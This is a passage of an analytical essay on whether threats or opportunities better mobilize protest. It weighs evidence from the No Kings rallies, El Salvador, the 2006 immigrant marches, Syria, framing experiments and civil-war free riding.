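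Accounts of turnout at the fourth round, on 17 October 2026, conflict. San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026) reports an estimated turnout of 9 million, the highest yet. But a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *'No Kings' Rallies Turn Focus to Voting* (2026) describes the rallies as more subdued than earlier ones and in many cases smaller. Several million people clearly took part in the movement, but the evidence that it kept growing is weaker.

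Participants mostly said they came because of things they opposed or feared. At the Washington protest in October 2025, researchers from American University approached every fifth person and surveyed 348. Of these, 80 percent cited Trump as a motivation and 74 percent cited immigration, according to Axios' *Your typical No Kings attendee in D.C., according to data* (2025). The same team surveyed a Washington protest the following March, about a month into the war with Iran. *No Kings protesters are firing up a movement built to win*, published in the newsletter The Cause, reports that the share who cited peace or opposition to war had risen from 43 to 73 percent. Immigration and Trump remained at about three quarters each.

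The increase in anti-war motives suggests that protesters respond to new threats, but it does not show that the war brought out many more of them. People who already planned to march could have added the war to their reasons. The respondents were also mostly local, with about 85 percent of those surveyed in March living in the District of Columbia, according to American University's *No Kings 3 Turns Out Locals from Across the DMV*.

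Indivisible's *National Survey on No Kings 3 Protests* (2026), published by one of the organizing groups, found similar motives. Asked for up to three main reasons for joining the March protests, 68 percent of participants chose presidential overreach or abuse of power, 51 percent opposition to particular policies, 49 percent attacks on immigrants or civil rights, and 43 percent the protection of democratic institutions. None of the reasons in the published results concerns winning something new or expecting the protest to succeed, so the survey provides little evidence about opportunity.

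It also seems to overstate attendance. Seven percent of the registered voters polled said they had taken part in person. With more than 170 million registered voters in the country, that would be about 12 million people, about 50 percent more than the organizers' own estimate.

The political setting supports the threat view more strongly than the stated motives do. Trump's party controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025, so his opponents had little access to national power when they began protesting in such numbers. Still, protesting was fairly safe for most of them. The Crowd Counting Consortium found no injuries or property damage at more than 99.5 percent of the June events. And when the midterm elections offered an opening, the coalition shifted its attention to early voting and turnout (Berger, 2026, *No Kings draws crowds with focus on early voting*).

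The people with the most to lose did not necessarily march. In the October 2025 survey, 86 percent of respondents were white. Dana Fisher, who leads the American University research, told Axios that people of colour were staying away because the authorities were making people like them disappear. The survey could not test her explanation because it reached only people who attended. If she is right, some of those facing the worst threat also faced the greatest risk from protesting, and in Goldstone and Tilly's terms that risk outweighed the threat.

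### Measuring a threat before anyone protests

Much of the evidence for the threat view comes from researchers who began with a movement and then looked for the threat behind it. Nearly every movement objects to something, so they can nearly always find a threat. Where nobody protests, they can say that the threat was too small or that people did not perceive it. Used this way, the theory fits any outcome, a criticism Goodwin and Jasper also made of broad definitions of opportunity.

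The same demand can also look like a gain or a loss depending on the starting point. Workers who strike for higher pay after a year of inflation are asking for more money than they have ever earned, but they may only be trying to recover the buying power they lost to rising prices. Almeida counts Occupy Wall Street as a response to an economic threat, though he says it wanted the government to intervene in the distribution of wealth, which many participants would have experienced as a gain. He also reclassifies outside allies as a group resource instead of an opportunity. Elite allies were among the most common opportunities in Goodwin's table, so that choice alone could make opportunity look considerably less important.

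To avoid this circularity, researchers need a measure of threat that does not depend on whether people protested. They can take it from records compiled for another purpose, as the militia studies did with job losses, or collect it before a campaign begins. Interviews at a march are too late for this, because organizers may have already taught the marchers to see the threat. Almeida notes that activists may have to identify a harm and convincingly blame someone for it before people will mobilize. Researchers should also specify in advance whose loss counts, the starting point for measuring it, and how large and likely it is. They must record the risk of repression separately and include people who stayed home.

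Researchers could do all this in the dam town, where the engineers' map shows which farms the reservoir will cover and which lie just above the waterline. Farmers on both sides of the line deal with the same ministry and police and belong to the same cooperative, so they have similar chances of success and face similar repression. Before the first meeting, researchers could ask each farmer how likely they think the dam is and what they expect to lose, then record who joins the campaign. If farmers below the line join at a higher rate, the expected loss is the most likely reason. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because farmers above the line might join out of loyalty to their neighbours.

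Even a large difference would show only that a threat mobilizes people, not that it mobilizes them more than an opportunity does. To compare the two, researchers would need a similar valley where the government might irrigate the farms on one side of a line, and where those farms stood to gain about as much as the flooded ones stood to lose.

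## The view that opportunities build organizations and threats activate them

A third view is that opportunity and threat matter at different stages of mobilization. While a government is fairly open, people form unions, parish groups and student associations, mostly to pursue modest gains. If the government later turns on them, they already have organizations with which to resist. A researcher who looks only at the year of the revolt will see the threat but miss the opening that came years earlier.

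Almeida (2003), in *Opportunity organizations and threat-induced contention*, developed this argument from the history of El Salvador between 1962 and 1981.

### El Salvador

Almeida compiled records of protest events across the two decades and read them alongside archives and earlier histories. He found two waves of protest, the first during a period of opportunity and the second during a period of threat.

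The army had ruled El Salvador since 1931. In the 1960s it began to let opposition parties compete for offices that mattered, and in 1964 José Napoleón Duarte, a Christian Democrat, became mayor of the capital. Almeida argues that competitive elections and access to officials gave the regime's opponents a reason to form lasting organizations. Schoolteachers founded a national association in 1965, Catholic priests helped peasants form cooperatives, and unions and student groups grew. In the first wave of protest, beginning in the late 1960s, these organizations mostly pressed for reforms. The teachers, for instance, held national strikes in 1968 and 1971.

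The regime closed in 1972, when it denied Duarte the presidency in the first of four fraudulent national elections and soldiers occupied the national university. Almeida identifies three threats that grew in the following years: economic problems that people blamed on the state, the erosion of rights, and repression. A second wave of protest came in the later 1970s, and it was more disruptive and more violent than the first. If protest depended on openings, it should have died away. Organizations from the open years carried out much of this protest. The teachers' association joined with peasant and student groups in the Popular Revolutionary Bloc, founded in 1975. The Bloc's members occupied churches and government buildings, and by 1981 the country was at war.

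The organizations people had built while the regime was open survived after it closed. Once fraud made votes worthless, an association that had spent years petitioning and voting had little reason to keep doing so, but it still had its members, its meeting places and its experience running strikes.

The study's main strength is that it follows one country's organizations through both periods. But the second period brought opportunities as well as threats. In July 1979 revolutionaries took power in nearby Nicaragua, and that October junior officers overthrew the Salvadoran president, splitting the elite in the way opportunity theorists describe. Some of the largest marches came in the months after the coup, so opportunity may have contributed to them too.

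In a society that never had an open period, this account predicts much less protest from an equally severe threat. People might riot briefly, emigrate or keep quiet, but few would know whom to call or how to keep a strike going. The account also implies that a government planning to harm a group would face less resistance if it broke up the group's organizations first.

El Salvador's own history includes a difficult case for this prediction. General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez had ruled since 1931 and had killed thousands of people after a peasant revolt in 1932. In 1944, after he executed officers who had tried to overthrow him, students, doctors, shopkeepers and bank clerks joined a general strike, and he soon resigned. The strikers had universities and workplaces in which to meet, but they had had no recent period of liberalization in which to organize.

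### The organizational base

A better way to test how much the organizational base matters is to compare places that face the same threat but have different bases, because one country's history cannot show this. Such comparisons are useful because threats often fail to produce movements. *To Act or Not to Act* examined 20 communities facing controversial energy projects and found that movements emerged in only 10.

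The American immigrant marches of 2006 come close to this test. The bill that provoked them, H.R. 4437, threatened undocumented immigrants in every state. People marched in hundreds of cities and towns between February and May, and estimates for one march in Los Angeles range from 500,000 to 1.3 million, according to Hoban (2008). But turnout varied widely from place to place.

Part of the explanation may be the Immigrant Workers Freedom Ride, a union-led campaign in the autumn of 2003. According to In These Times' *The Road to Citizenship*, nearly 1,000 immigrants and supporters crossed the country in imitation of the civil rights movement's Freedom Rides. The writer Justin Akers Chacón, quoted in Socialist Call's *When Millions Marched for Immigrant Rights* (2026), says that the tour passed through more than a hundred cities and that people formed a local organizing committee in each. Some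 of the committees were in union branches led by workers who had become citizens through an earlier amnesty. He thinks this helped connect the people who organized the marches and strikes three years later.

A national study by Bloemraad, Voss and Lee, which Almeida cites, found that the places that held marches in 2006 closely matched the places the riders had visited. If Akers Chacón is right, the history resembles El Salvador's, in that the amnesty was an opening that gave some immigrants the security to lead, the rides linked them to one another, and the bill then gave them a threat to organize against.

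The match between the two maps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organizers of the rides had good reason to choose cities with many immigrants and active unions. Such cities might have held large marches in 2006 even if no bus had stopped there. Mora's study of four low-income cities in California's Central Valley, also cited by Almeida, reduces this problem by comparing more similar places. Protests lasted much longer in the cities that had more activist organizations before 2006. But the sample is small, and the finding concerns the length of protests rather than whether they began.

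The organizational base also has to fit the people under threat. Zepeda-Millán argues that New York's marches were smaller than they could have been partly because its immigrants were so diverse. Organizers had to approach many different media outlets, print flyers in several languages and reconcile groups that wanted different policies. Organizers in places with more homogeneous immigrant populations could skip most of that work.

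The Zinn Education Project notes that the bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. By then the marchers' aims had grown. Hoban reports that the first protests opposed the bill, while people at later ones demanded more than its rejection. The marchers had mobilized against a threat, and once they were organized they also pursued gains.

Larger comparisons show the same pattern. Almeida's own research on thousands of local protests against free-market reforms in Central America found that municipalities were more likely to join in if they had universities, labour associations, left-wing opposition parties, non-governmental organizations, government offices and highways. (Highways may not belong in this list, because besides helping people reach a protest, they give protesters something to block and help reporters get there.) In the United States, strikes against economic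 restructuring were much more forceful in states with strong unions. Vasi and Suh studied the spread of Occupy encampments across more than 900 American cities and found that even this movement, which was proud of having no formal leadership, benefited from universities and existing circles of progressive activists.

### Pipelines: threat and opportunity together

In the Salvadoran sequence, the threat came years after the opening. The two can also occur together, in what Almeida calls a "hybrid" environment. His example is a set of 11 pipeline projects that Boudet, McAdam and colleagues (2010) compared in *Site Fights* to find out why some large projects meet intense opposition while others do not.

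Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, suits small samples. Researchers score every case from 0 to 1 on the outcome and on each possible cause. A cause counts as necessary if its score is at least as high as the outcome's in all or nearly all cases. Suppose three pipelines scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for opposition, and 1, 0.7 and 0.4 for public consultation. Consultation would count as necessary for opposition, because its score is higher for all three pipelines.

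In the study, public consultation and Western funding both qualified as necessary conditions, and Boudet and colleagues classify both as political opportunities. A consultation gives opponents a hearing, and a Western lender presumably gives them an institution they can publicly shame. Among the threats, opposition was linked to projects that did not compensate the host country and to projects that carried some environmental or social risk, though not necessarily a very large one.

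This result is hard to reconcile with a simple threat view, on which the most harmful pipelines should have met the most resistance. It suggests that once people face some threat, their chance of being heard may matter more than the size of the threat. With only 11 projects, though, recoding one or two cases could change which conditions count as necessary. Consultation may also be more than an opportunity. At a public meeting, villagers learn what the pipeline will do to them and meet neighbours who are just as worried, so the meeting may both reveal the threat and lead them to organize. Companies may also consult mainly where they already expect trouble, in which case the opposition would partly explain the consultation.

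### The closing window

A single event can also be both a threat and an opportunity because it sets a deadline. A group that expects to lose its ability to resist has a reason to act while it still can.

In the dam town, marching would lower the chance of the dam by 0.3. The valley is worth 100 to the farmers, so marching would save them 30 on average, while the police would do them 20 in harm. But if they could march just as effectively next year, they might sensibly wait to see whether the ministry drops the plan. Now suppose the government announces that it will dissolve their cooperative in January. Without the cooperative, a march next year would lower the chance of the dam by only 0.1. It would save them 10 and still bring 20 in harm, so marching is worthwhile only before January.

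The announcement mainly affects when the farmers act, because it makes waiting worse without making this year's march more effective. If they expected 40 worth of harm from the police, that harm would still outweigh the march's expected benefit, with or without the deadline. The announcement could change that only because the cooperative is itself worth defending, since the farmers would need it against the next dam too. If the march had the same chance of saving the cooperative as of saving the valley, the two together would have to be worth more than about 133 to justify marching, because 0.3 × 133 is about 40.

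South Korea had such a deadline on the night of 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, his commanders banned political activity and demonstrations, and soldiers went to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to end martial law by majority vote. Crowds hurried to the building, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously to lift the decree. The decree was the threat, and it also made clear that people had only a few hours to stop it. South Koreans also had plenty of practice, having protested for months in 2016 and 2017 until an earlier president was removed from office.

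The revolts in Nazi ghettos and camps may be an extreme case of the same logic, since many of the rebels expected to die whatever they did.

The closing-window argument explains a sudden rush of protest better than it explains El Salvador, where the second wave came years after the stolen election of 1972 and the regime had been closing throughout that time. The argument also requires people to recognize the deadline. Opposition leaders who believe the next election will be fair have a reason to wait for it, and they may learn too late that it was their last chance. To test the argument, researchers could check whether protest rises before a known deadline and falls after it, and whether the groups about to lose their organizations act first.

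### Syria: an uprising without an earlier opening

Syria in 2011 is a harder test, because decades of authoritarian rule had left little room for independent politics. In *Rethinking the promotion of democracy after the Syrian uprising*, Leenders (2012) argues that the country's parties, rights groups and non-governmental organizations neither prompted the uprising nor organized it. Sustained protest began on 18 March in Dar'a, a provincial town near the Jordanian border that hardly anyone had expected to lead a revolt.

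The immediate threat was police abuse. In *Social Movement Theory and the Onset of the Popular Uprising in Syria*, Leenders writes that people in Dar'a heard the authorities had arrested and abused two local women, and had then arrested and tortured 15 schoolchildren for drawing anti-government graffiti. When a member of parliament asked for the children's release, a local security chief replied by insulting the town's women. The opportunity came from abroad, where protesters had just brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. The Syrian state had not visibly weakened, but many Syrians now thought they could challenge it. Kurzman had described a similar change of perception in Iran.

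Leenders finds the organization in everyday life. About seven large clans made up most of the province's population, and many families lived from labour migration or from trade and smuggling across the border. For years, people had been able to say things to relatives and workmates that they could not say in public. Once the protests began, relatives abroad supplied satellite phones, and villagers used money from migrants to get through strikes. Drivers smuggled video of the protests into Jordan on memory cards and returned with food, medical supplies and weapons. The clans also pressured members to take part, or at least not to oppose the movement.

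Dar'a therefore had an organizational base, though no period of liberalization had built it. The case supports the claim that threatened people need some way to organize, but counts against the claim that an earlier political opening has to provide it. Counting clans and smugglers as organization, however, makes it harder to disprove that organization is necessary. Nearly every town has families and traders, so a researcher who starts from a revolt can almost always find a network behind it. Leenders also could not do fieldwork in Syria during the uprising, so he relied heavily on online video and on a few interviews by phone and internet.

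In some places, organization followed protest. *Revolution in Syria* distinguishes two patterns in the early weeks. Some activists gathered in public spaces and demanded rights for all citizens, and their first demonstrations encouraged people to form new networks. In smaller communities, people with local grievances relied on existing dense networks and often responded with violence when state agents attacked their members.

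Othman Agha's *Urban Basis of Political Protest in Syria* (2026) compares places that mobilized with places that stayed quiet, which Leenders's account does not do. It covers neighbourhoods in Dar'a, Hama and Deir ez-Zor from 2011 to 2013. Some became centres of protest, while others next to them, under similar repression, never mobilized or soon gave up. Using the same method as the pipeline study, Agha found 13 combinations of conditions that led to mobilization, so no single kind of base seems to have been indispensable. Early on, being near a mosque network or a protest square and far from security buildings helped a neighbourhood mobilize. Solidarity within the neighbourhood became increasingly decisive later, after repression had pushed protesters out of the central squares and the conflict had turned into a war. As in the Central Valley, local ties seem to have mattered most for keeping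 protest going.

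## Whether a loss moves people more than an equal gain

Organization helps people both resist losses and pursue gains, so it cannot explain why threats would mobilize them better than opportunities. One of Tilly's explanations, proposed in 1978, was that people inflate the value of what they have when somebody tries to take it. The following year, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which stated the idea more exactly.

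In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a change from a starting point, usually what they have now. Loss aversion can lead them to refuse a favourable bet. Suppose someone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and a friend offers her a coin toss in which she would win $150 or lose $100. On average she would gain $25. But to her, losing $100 is as bad as winning $200 is good, so she refuses.

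Loss aversion also affects political opinions. In *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* (2019), Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson review research that found people prefer policies that avoid losses to policies that promote gains. But people may not act on these preferences, because campaigning for a policy, unlike approving of it, takes time or money, and people often don't do what they say they will.

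### From private choices to shared goods

The woman in the coin toss can avoid the loss by refusing the bet, but whether a farmer in the dam town loses his field depends mostly on what other people do.

Suppose a farmer's field is worth $10,000 and joining a march would raise the chance of saving it by 1 in 10,000. Marching is then worth $1 to him but costs him $50 in lost wages. If he weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the $1 counts as $2, but the lost wages are also a loss and count as $100, so he stays home. He would also stay home if the march offered the same chance of gaining a second field, because he would be comparing $1 with $100.

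In this example, loss aversion changes his decision only about acts that cost between 50 cents and $1, which he would do to save a field but not to gain one. Loss aversion should therefore be easiest to detect in cheap acts such as posting a card, and an experiment that detects it there provides little evidence about who would risk arrest. The calculation leaves out anger and duty, which also lead people to march and which a loss may well provoke more strongly than a gain would.

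However, losses do not clearly provoke stronger emotions than gains. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* pooled more than 30 years of experiments on 5,772 people. Messages about gains raised positive emotions by 0.31 of a standard deviation, and messages about losses raised negative emotions by 0.22. Both effects were small, with that of gains if anything slightly larger.

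### Letters to women in Ohio

Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, compared threat and opportunity using real donations. They worked with the Ohio branch of the National Abortion and Reproductive Rights Action League (NARAL), which campaigned for legal abortion. They randomly chose 9,000 women who were registered Democrats but not NARAL members from the six postal districts of Franklin County with the most NARAL members. They randomly assigned each woman to receive one of three letters.

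Every letter asked for a donation and enclosed a postcard for the woman to sign and return, urging President Clinton to support abortion rights. The threat letter warned that powerful members of Congress were trying to ban abortion except where pregnancy endangered a woman's life, to outlaw one method of abortion, and to stop women in the armed forces from paying for abortions abroad. The opportunity letter reported that powerful members were trying to abolish waiting periods, parental-consent rules, and limits on insurance coverage and on information about abortion. The control letter mentioned neither effort. Congress was considering bills of both kinds at the time.

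The post office returned 1,322 letters, which left 7,678 that presumably arrived.

| Letter | Delivered | Donors | Signed postcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not. They compared each letter with the control letter, and only the threat letter passed their test for an effect. The test was lenient because it was one-tailed, looking for a difference only in the predicted direction, and used the 10 percent level. But the threat letter drew eleven donors, only one more than the opportunity letter, and that difference cannot show that threat beats opportunity.

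Even the comparison between the threat letter and the control letter depends on only 17 donors. In a simple two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

Researchers nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence for threat. Mann writes in a blog post for the London School of Economics that the experiment's negative message increased contributions compared with its positive one.

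The clearest difference in the experiment favours opportunity. Women who received the opportunity letter returned 39 postcards, compared with 23 from those who received the threat letter. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment made several comparisons, which raises the likelihood that at least one would show a striking difference by chance.

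Miller and Krosnick suggest that people choose whichever act seems likely to work. A woman who feared hostile bills might have preferred to pay an organization to fight them, since Congress could override a presidential veto. One who heard that Congress was already moving her way might have thought it useful to encourage a sympathetic president. If they are right, threat and opportunity may affect the kind of action people take more than the amount.

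Two features of the design make the donation result still harder to interpret. The loss, a ban on nearly all abortions, was a much bigger change than the gain, an end to waiting periods, yet the threat letter had no clear advantage. The control letter was also not neutral, because it began by saying that safe abortions were harder to obtain than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had legalized abortion nationwide.

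However, the experiment may understate the effect of threat. NARAL had probably sent these women many urgent appeals already, and none of the women had joined. Miller and Krosnick suggest that they may have had "threat fatigue", and that threats may be better at recruiting new members than at keeping existing ones active.

### Messages that persuade without mobilizing

*Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* (Levine and Kline, 2019) tested gain and loss messages about climate change in field and survey experiments. The loss messages could mobilize people less than the gain messages even when they were more persuasive. An organizer who judged messages only by whether people agreed with them might therefore choose the one that mobilized fewer people.

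An earlier working paper by Levine and Kline, *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, suggests one reason. They studied people who had recently had health problems, and argue that when an issue threatens the material well-being of people already short of related resources, they become more concerned about it but less willing to spend what they have left on activism. A farmer who has just lost a harvest might likewise worry more about the dam than his neighbours do, yet be less able to give up a day's work to oppose it. If so, warnings about losses may be least likely to mobilize the people whom those losses would hurt most.

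Mann and colleagues ran four larger field experiments with civic organizations. In the first, callers phoned registered voters in four states on the weekend before the 2010 election. They asked some people to get involved to "improve the economy and enjoy clean air and clean water", and others to "avoid job loss and protect clean air and clean water". Public records later showed who had voted.

The other three experiments measured an act people could take immediately, because the effect of a phone call might fade before election day. Callers told likely supporters of environmental causes that their governor wanted to weaken a pollution rule, then offered to connect them to her office. One script described the benefits of keeping the rule, and the other described the harm from losing it. The rule covered carbon pollution in the first of these experiments and toxic waste from oil and gas wells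 in the other two.

| Experiment | People reached | Acted after positive script | Acted after negative script | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, November 2010 | 17,117 | 37.2% | 38.0% | +0.8 |
| Carbon rule, December 2011 | 1,040 | 20.8% | 19.3% | −1.5 |
| Waste rule, January 2012 | 974 | 20.2% | 26.0% | +5.8 |
| Waste rule, April 2012 | 2,057 | 22.9% | 23.3% | +0.3 |

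Only the January 2012 result was statistically significant. Because the state postponed its decision, the researchers could repeat that experiment with the same scripts and twice as many people. The effect almost disappeared, and they think the January result was probably luck. When all four experiments are pooled, the negative script has an advantage of 0.9 points with a standard error of 0.8, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.5 points.

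People could notice the difference between the scripts, as a separate sample was more likely to describe the negative ones in negative terms. Mann's explanation is that the laboratory games in which losses motivate people usually involve no meaningful personal sacrifice, while healthy behaviour, which warnings can also encourage, directly benefits the person who changes. Political action requires some personal sacrifice and mostly benefits others.

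The experiments are good evidence that organizers gain little by rewording an appeal, but they don't test whether threats mobilize people better than opportunities. In all three experiments with the governor, both scripts mentioned that she wanted to overturn or weaken an existing rule, so everyone heard about the same threat.

### Harm that somebody does

Survey experiments offer more support for loss aversion. Bergstrand's *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (2014) compared people's reactions to grievances involving a loss with their reactions to those involving a gain. People judged the losses more unjust, immoral and important, and reacted to them more emotionally. They also said they were more willing to engage in activism and expected more of the public to support the cause.

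The same experiment compared harms that someone caused with harms that someone failed to prevent. People blamed the perpetrators more for harms they had caused, felt more strongly about those harms and were more willing to join a campaign. Psychologists call this omission bias. In the dam town, it would make people angrier at a minister who orders a valley flooded than at one who lets an old levee collapse, even if the same fields end up under water.

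Outside experiments, the two biases are hard to separate. Somebody usually has to act to take away a right or a pasture, while people often miss out on a gain because nobody acted. When a threat produces a large protest, people may therefore be responding to having someone to blame as much as to the loss. This would help explain why Almeida thinks organizers need to blame someone convincingly before people will mobilize.

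Bergstrand's experiment is more relevant to Tilly's claim than the phone scripts are, because it varied the grievance itself rather than only its wording. But it measured willingness to act, and the Ohio letters and the phone calls give reason to doubt that greater willingness would lead to more action.

### Pairing a threat with an opportunity

Organizers can combine threat and opportunity in the same appeal. The political scientist Vanessa Cruz Nichols tested such appeals in online experiments with Latino adults in the United States. Poliscidata's *Mixing Hope and Fear Mobilizes Latino Immigration Activism*, a summary of the study as published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025, reports that combining threat with opportunity, or fear with hope, increased several kinds of political participation in both experiments, which had 1,001 and 1,266 participants.

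An earlier draft describes the design in more detail and reports less clear-cut results. In the first experiment, which Cruz Nichols describes in *Rising to the Challenge*, participants in 2016 read a fictional alert from an immigration campaign. The threat version warned of a Senate bill to end birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants. The opportunity version announced a bill to give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship. A third group read about both bills, and a control group read about smartphone apps.

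Participants could then send a real electronic postcard to their senators. The paired alert raised the share who did so by about 10 percentage points compared with both the control group and each single alert. Neither the threat alert nor the opportunity alert had a detectable effect on its own. The paired alert also raised people's stated likelihood of joining a march by about 5 points, though the evidence for that was weaker. The opportunity alert lowered people's stated likelihood of voting by about 5 points, which fits the old worry that good news encourages free riding.

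The paired alert was longer and covered two bills, so it might have worked only because it gave people more to respond to. But Cruz Nichols reports that its advantage remained in a follow-up where the single alerts were the same length and also covered two issues.

The second experiment, in 2017, asked people to write about what in the immigration debate made them fearful, hopeful or both. In the draft's analysis of 978 of them, writing about both had no overall effect on participation, while writing about fear alone made people more likely to send a postcard. Among Democrats, writing about both did increase stated willingness to volunteer and to talk about politics. The published analysis includes more participants and reports a clearer benefit. This difference suggests that the experiment's result depends on how researchers select and analyse the sample.

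Goldstone and Tilly's account suggests that pairing a threat with an opportunity should help, since threatened people have no practical reason to act unless acting might help them. Cruz Nichols draws on a similar finding by the sociologists Ion Bogdan Vasi and Michael Macy. In their experiment, news of a crisis led people to act only when a second message assured them that collective action could work. Her own paired alert instead offered a better policy to campaign for, but it may also have made people feel less helpless.

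The largest recent experiment also supports messages about what people can achieve together. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate activism on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently successful message described campaigns that had won and told people that taking part would make them happier. Compared with no message, it raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as sharing a video or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points. It raised political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives, by 6 points.

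Some messages about loss did well too, particularly on the two outcomes that required effort or money. One that called climate change a threat to the American way of life and described protecting the environment as patriotic was the most effective at getting people to write a letter, which the researchers delivered to their representative. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise the share who wrote from 41 percent in the control group to about 47 percent. An appeal to keep America's landscapes pure, which also stressed what climate change was destroying, raised donations the most. A message about climate change as a threat to health seemed at first to increase financial support, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

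None of these results isolates loss aversion. The patriotic message combined a threat with national pride, and the landscape message combined a loss with ideas of purity. Follow-up work by Goldwert and colleagues suggests that the most consistent message worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that they could make a difference together.

### Losses outside the experiment

In all these experiments, only the message differs between the groups, and all the participants live under the same laws and face the same dangers. By contrast, a real threat can close someone's workplace, give neighbours something to talk about for weeks, and bring organizers to the door. Tilly's claim is about changes of that kind, so weak effects of wording do not refute it.

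The Ohio letters and Cruz Nichols's first study are the experiments that come closest to testing Tilly's claim. Each compared people told about a possible loss with people told about a possible gain, and recorded something they did. Neither found a clear advantage for threat. But neither matched the loss and the gain in size, and signing a postcard is a very small part of what Tilly meant by collective action.

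Studies of real threats lack an equal gain for comparison. *Latino Collective Action in The United States 1990-2009* tracks monthly immigrant-related protests in nine metropolitan areas and finds significantly more in the month after lawmakers introduced anti-immigrant bills. This is better evidence than any letter that a threatened loss can lead people to protest, but it does not show whether a bill offering immigrants an equal gain would have done the same.

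Real threats do not always mobilize people, either. *Threat, Mobilization, and Latino Voting in the 2018 Election* (Reny, Wilcox-Archuleta and Cruz Nichols, 2019) used a ten-week poll of 2,767 Latinos. Feeling threatened alone did not appear to raise voting, but feeling threatened combined with contact from a campaign did. Campaigns may have contacted people who were already likely to vote, so the poll cannot show how much the contact itself contributed.

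Researchers may be able to compare real losses and gains more fairly. According to Cruz Nichols, nearly 370 American local governments have proposed or adopted measures since 2005 to integrate or restrict undocumented immigrants. Researchers could compare protest by immigrants and their supporters after the two kinds of proposal, in places with similar organizations and policing. Driving licences would be a good place to start, because proposals to grant them and proposals to take them away concern the same document.

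## Whether acute threats overcome free riding

A farmer who weighs losses more heavily than gains will care more about saving his field, but he can still leave the marching to his neighbours. Under an acute threat, the town as a whole may have little reason to hold back because its people are about to lose everything, but each farmer's decision depends more on whether he will suffer personally for staying home.

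### One person's decision

Goldstone and Tilly's calculation concerns what a whole group gains and loses by protesting. A similar rule for one person follows the reasoning of Olson and Tullock but adds the danger of staying home. He should join when

pB + s > J − A

Here p is the chance that his joining decides whether the movement succeeds, B is what success is worth to him, and s is the private reward of taking part, such as pride. J is the private harm he expects if he joins, such as a beating, and A is the private harm he expects if he abstains.

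The rule comes from comparing his two choices. If q is the chance that the movement succeeds without him, he can expect (q + p)B + s − J from joining and qB − A from abstaining. He gets qB either way, so it doesn't affect his choice, which is why free riding is tempting.

Suppose a farmer in the dam town values success at $50,000 and the pride of taking part at $20. His chance of deciding the outcome is 1 in 100,000, and he expects $200 worth of harm from the police if he marches and none if he stays home. His effect on the outcome is worth only 50 cents to him, so he compares $20.50 with $200 and stays home. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

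| Situation | pB + s | J | A | J − A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police beat marchers | 20.5 | 200 | 0 | 200 | Abstain |
| Success is worth ten times as much | 25 | 200 | 0 | 200 | Abstain |
| Soldiers also raid the homes of people who stay behind | 20.5 | 200 | 190 | 10 | Join |
| Soldiers do the same extra harm to marchers | 20.5 | 390 | 190 | 200 | Abstain |

Raising the value of success tenfold adds only $4.50 to his expected gain from marching. That value would have to exceed $18 million, 360 times the original figure, for him to march despite the police. But he joins if staying home costs him $190, even though the valley is worth no more to him than before. If marchers bear the same $190 cost, the two costs cancel out and he stays home again.

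The flood belongs in B rather than A because, if the campaign fails, the water will cover his field whether or not he marched. Most harms that movements oppose are like this, including job losses, polluted air and bad laws. A bigger shared loss gives the town much more reason to act, but it gives each resident hardly any more private reason to take part. His decision can change if staying home is no longer safe.

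A shared threat could still raise s by making people angry, or ashamed to let their neighbours down. *Intergroup conflict*, a review of research on humans and other animals, lists material benefits and a person's reputation within the group among the reasons to fight for it. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* reports fairly robust evidence that exposure to conflict between groups makes people more helpful to members of their own group, though it is less clear that their underlying preferences change. For the farmer, s would have to rise about tenfold before it alone was enough to make him march.

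### When staying home is dangerous

In *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) argue that scholars of rebellion have implicitly assumed that staying out carries almost no risk. They argue that rebels face a free-rider problem only if joining is riskier than staying out, and in guerrilla wars it often isn't. Guerrillas hide among civilians, and soldiers who cannot tell them apart may attack people because of their village, age or sex. Joining may then be safer, because rebels have lookouts, hiding places and escape routes.

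A Greek villager recalled a German raid that caught only the men who had nothing to do with the partisans. The men who were involved with them usually slept outside the village, while the others had thought they were safe at home. In France, the rural resistance grew quickly only after the Germans began to conscript Frenchmen for forced labour. In El Salvador, the sociologist Jocelyn Viterna interviewed a representative sample of women and found that many of those who became guerrillas had joined mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign.

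Kalyvas and Kocher also calculated death rates for the Argolid, a rural region of southern Greece where a pro-communist resistance army fought German troops and collaborationist militias in 1943 and 1944. The two sides killed 4.82 percent of civilian men of military age. Among local fighters, 20 of about 500 rebels and 14 of about 300 militiamen died, a combined rate of 4.25 percent.

Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that fighters were clearly safer than civilians. The gap is too small to support this, since five more deaths among the fighters would have closed it. The civilian death rate also depends on an assumption that men aged 18 to 45 made up 30 percent of the population. This seems high, and a lower share would raise the civilian death rate. But the fighters' rate leaves out 15 local rebels who died in the battle for Athens in December 1944, after the Germans had left, and a man who joined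 in 1943 was taking that risk too. The figures better support the view that fighting and staying out were about equally dangerous.

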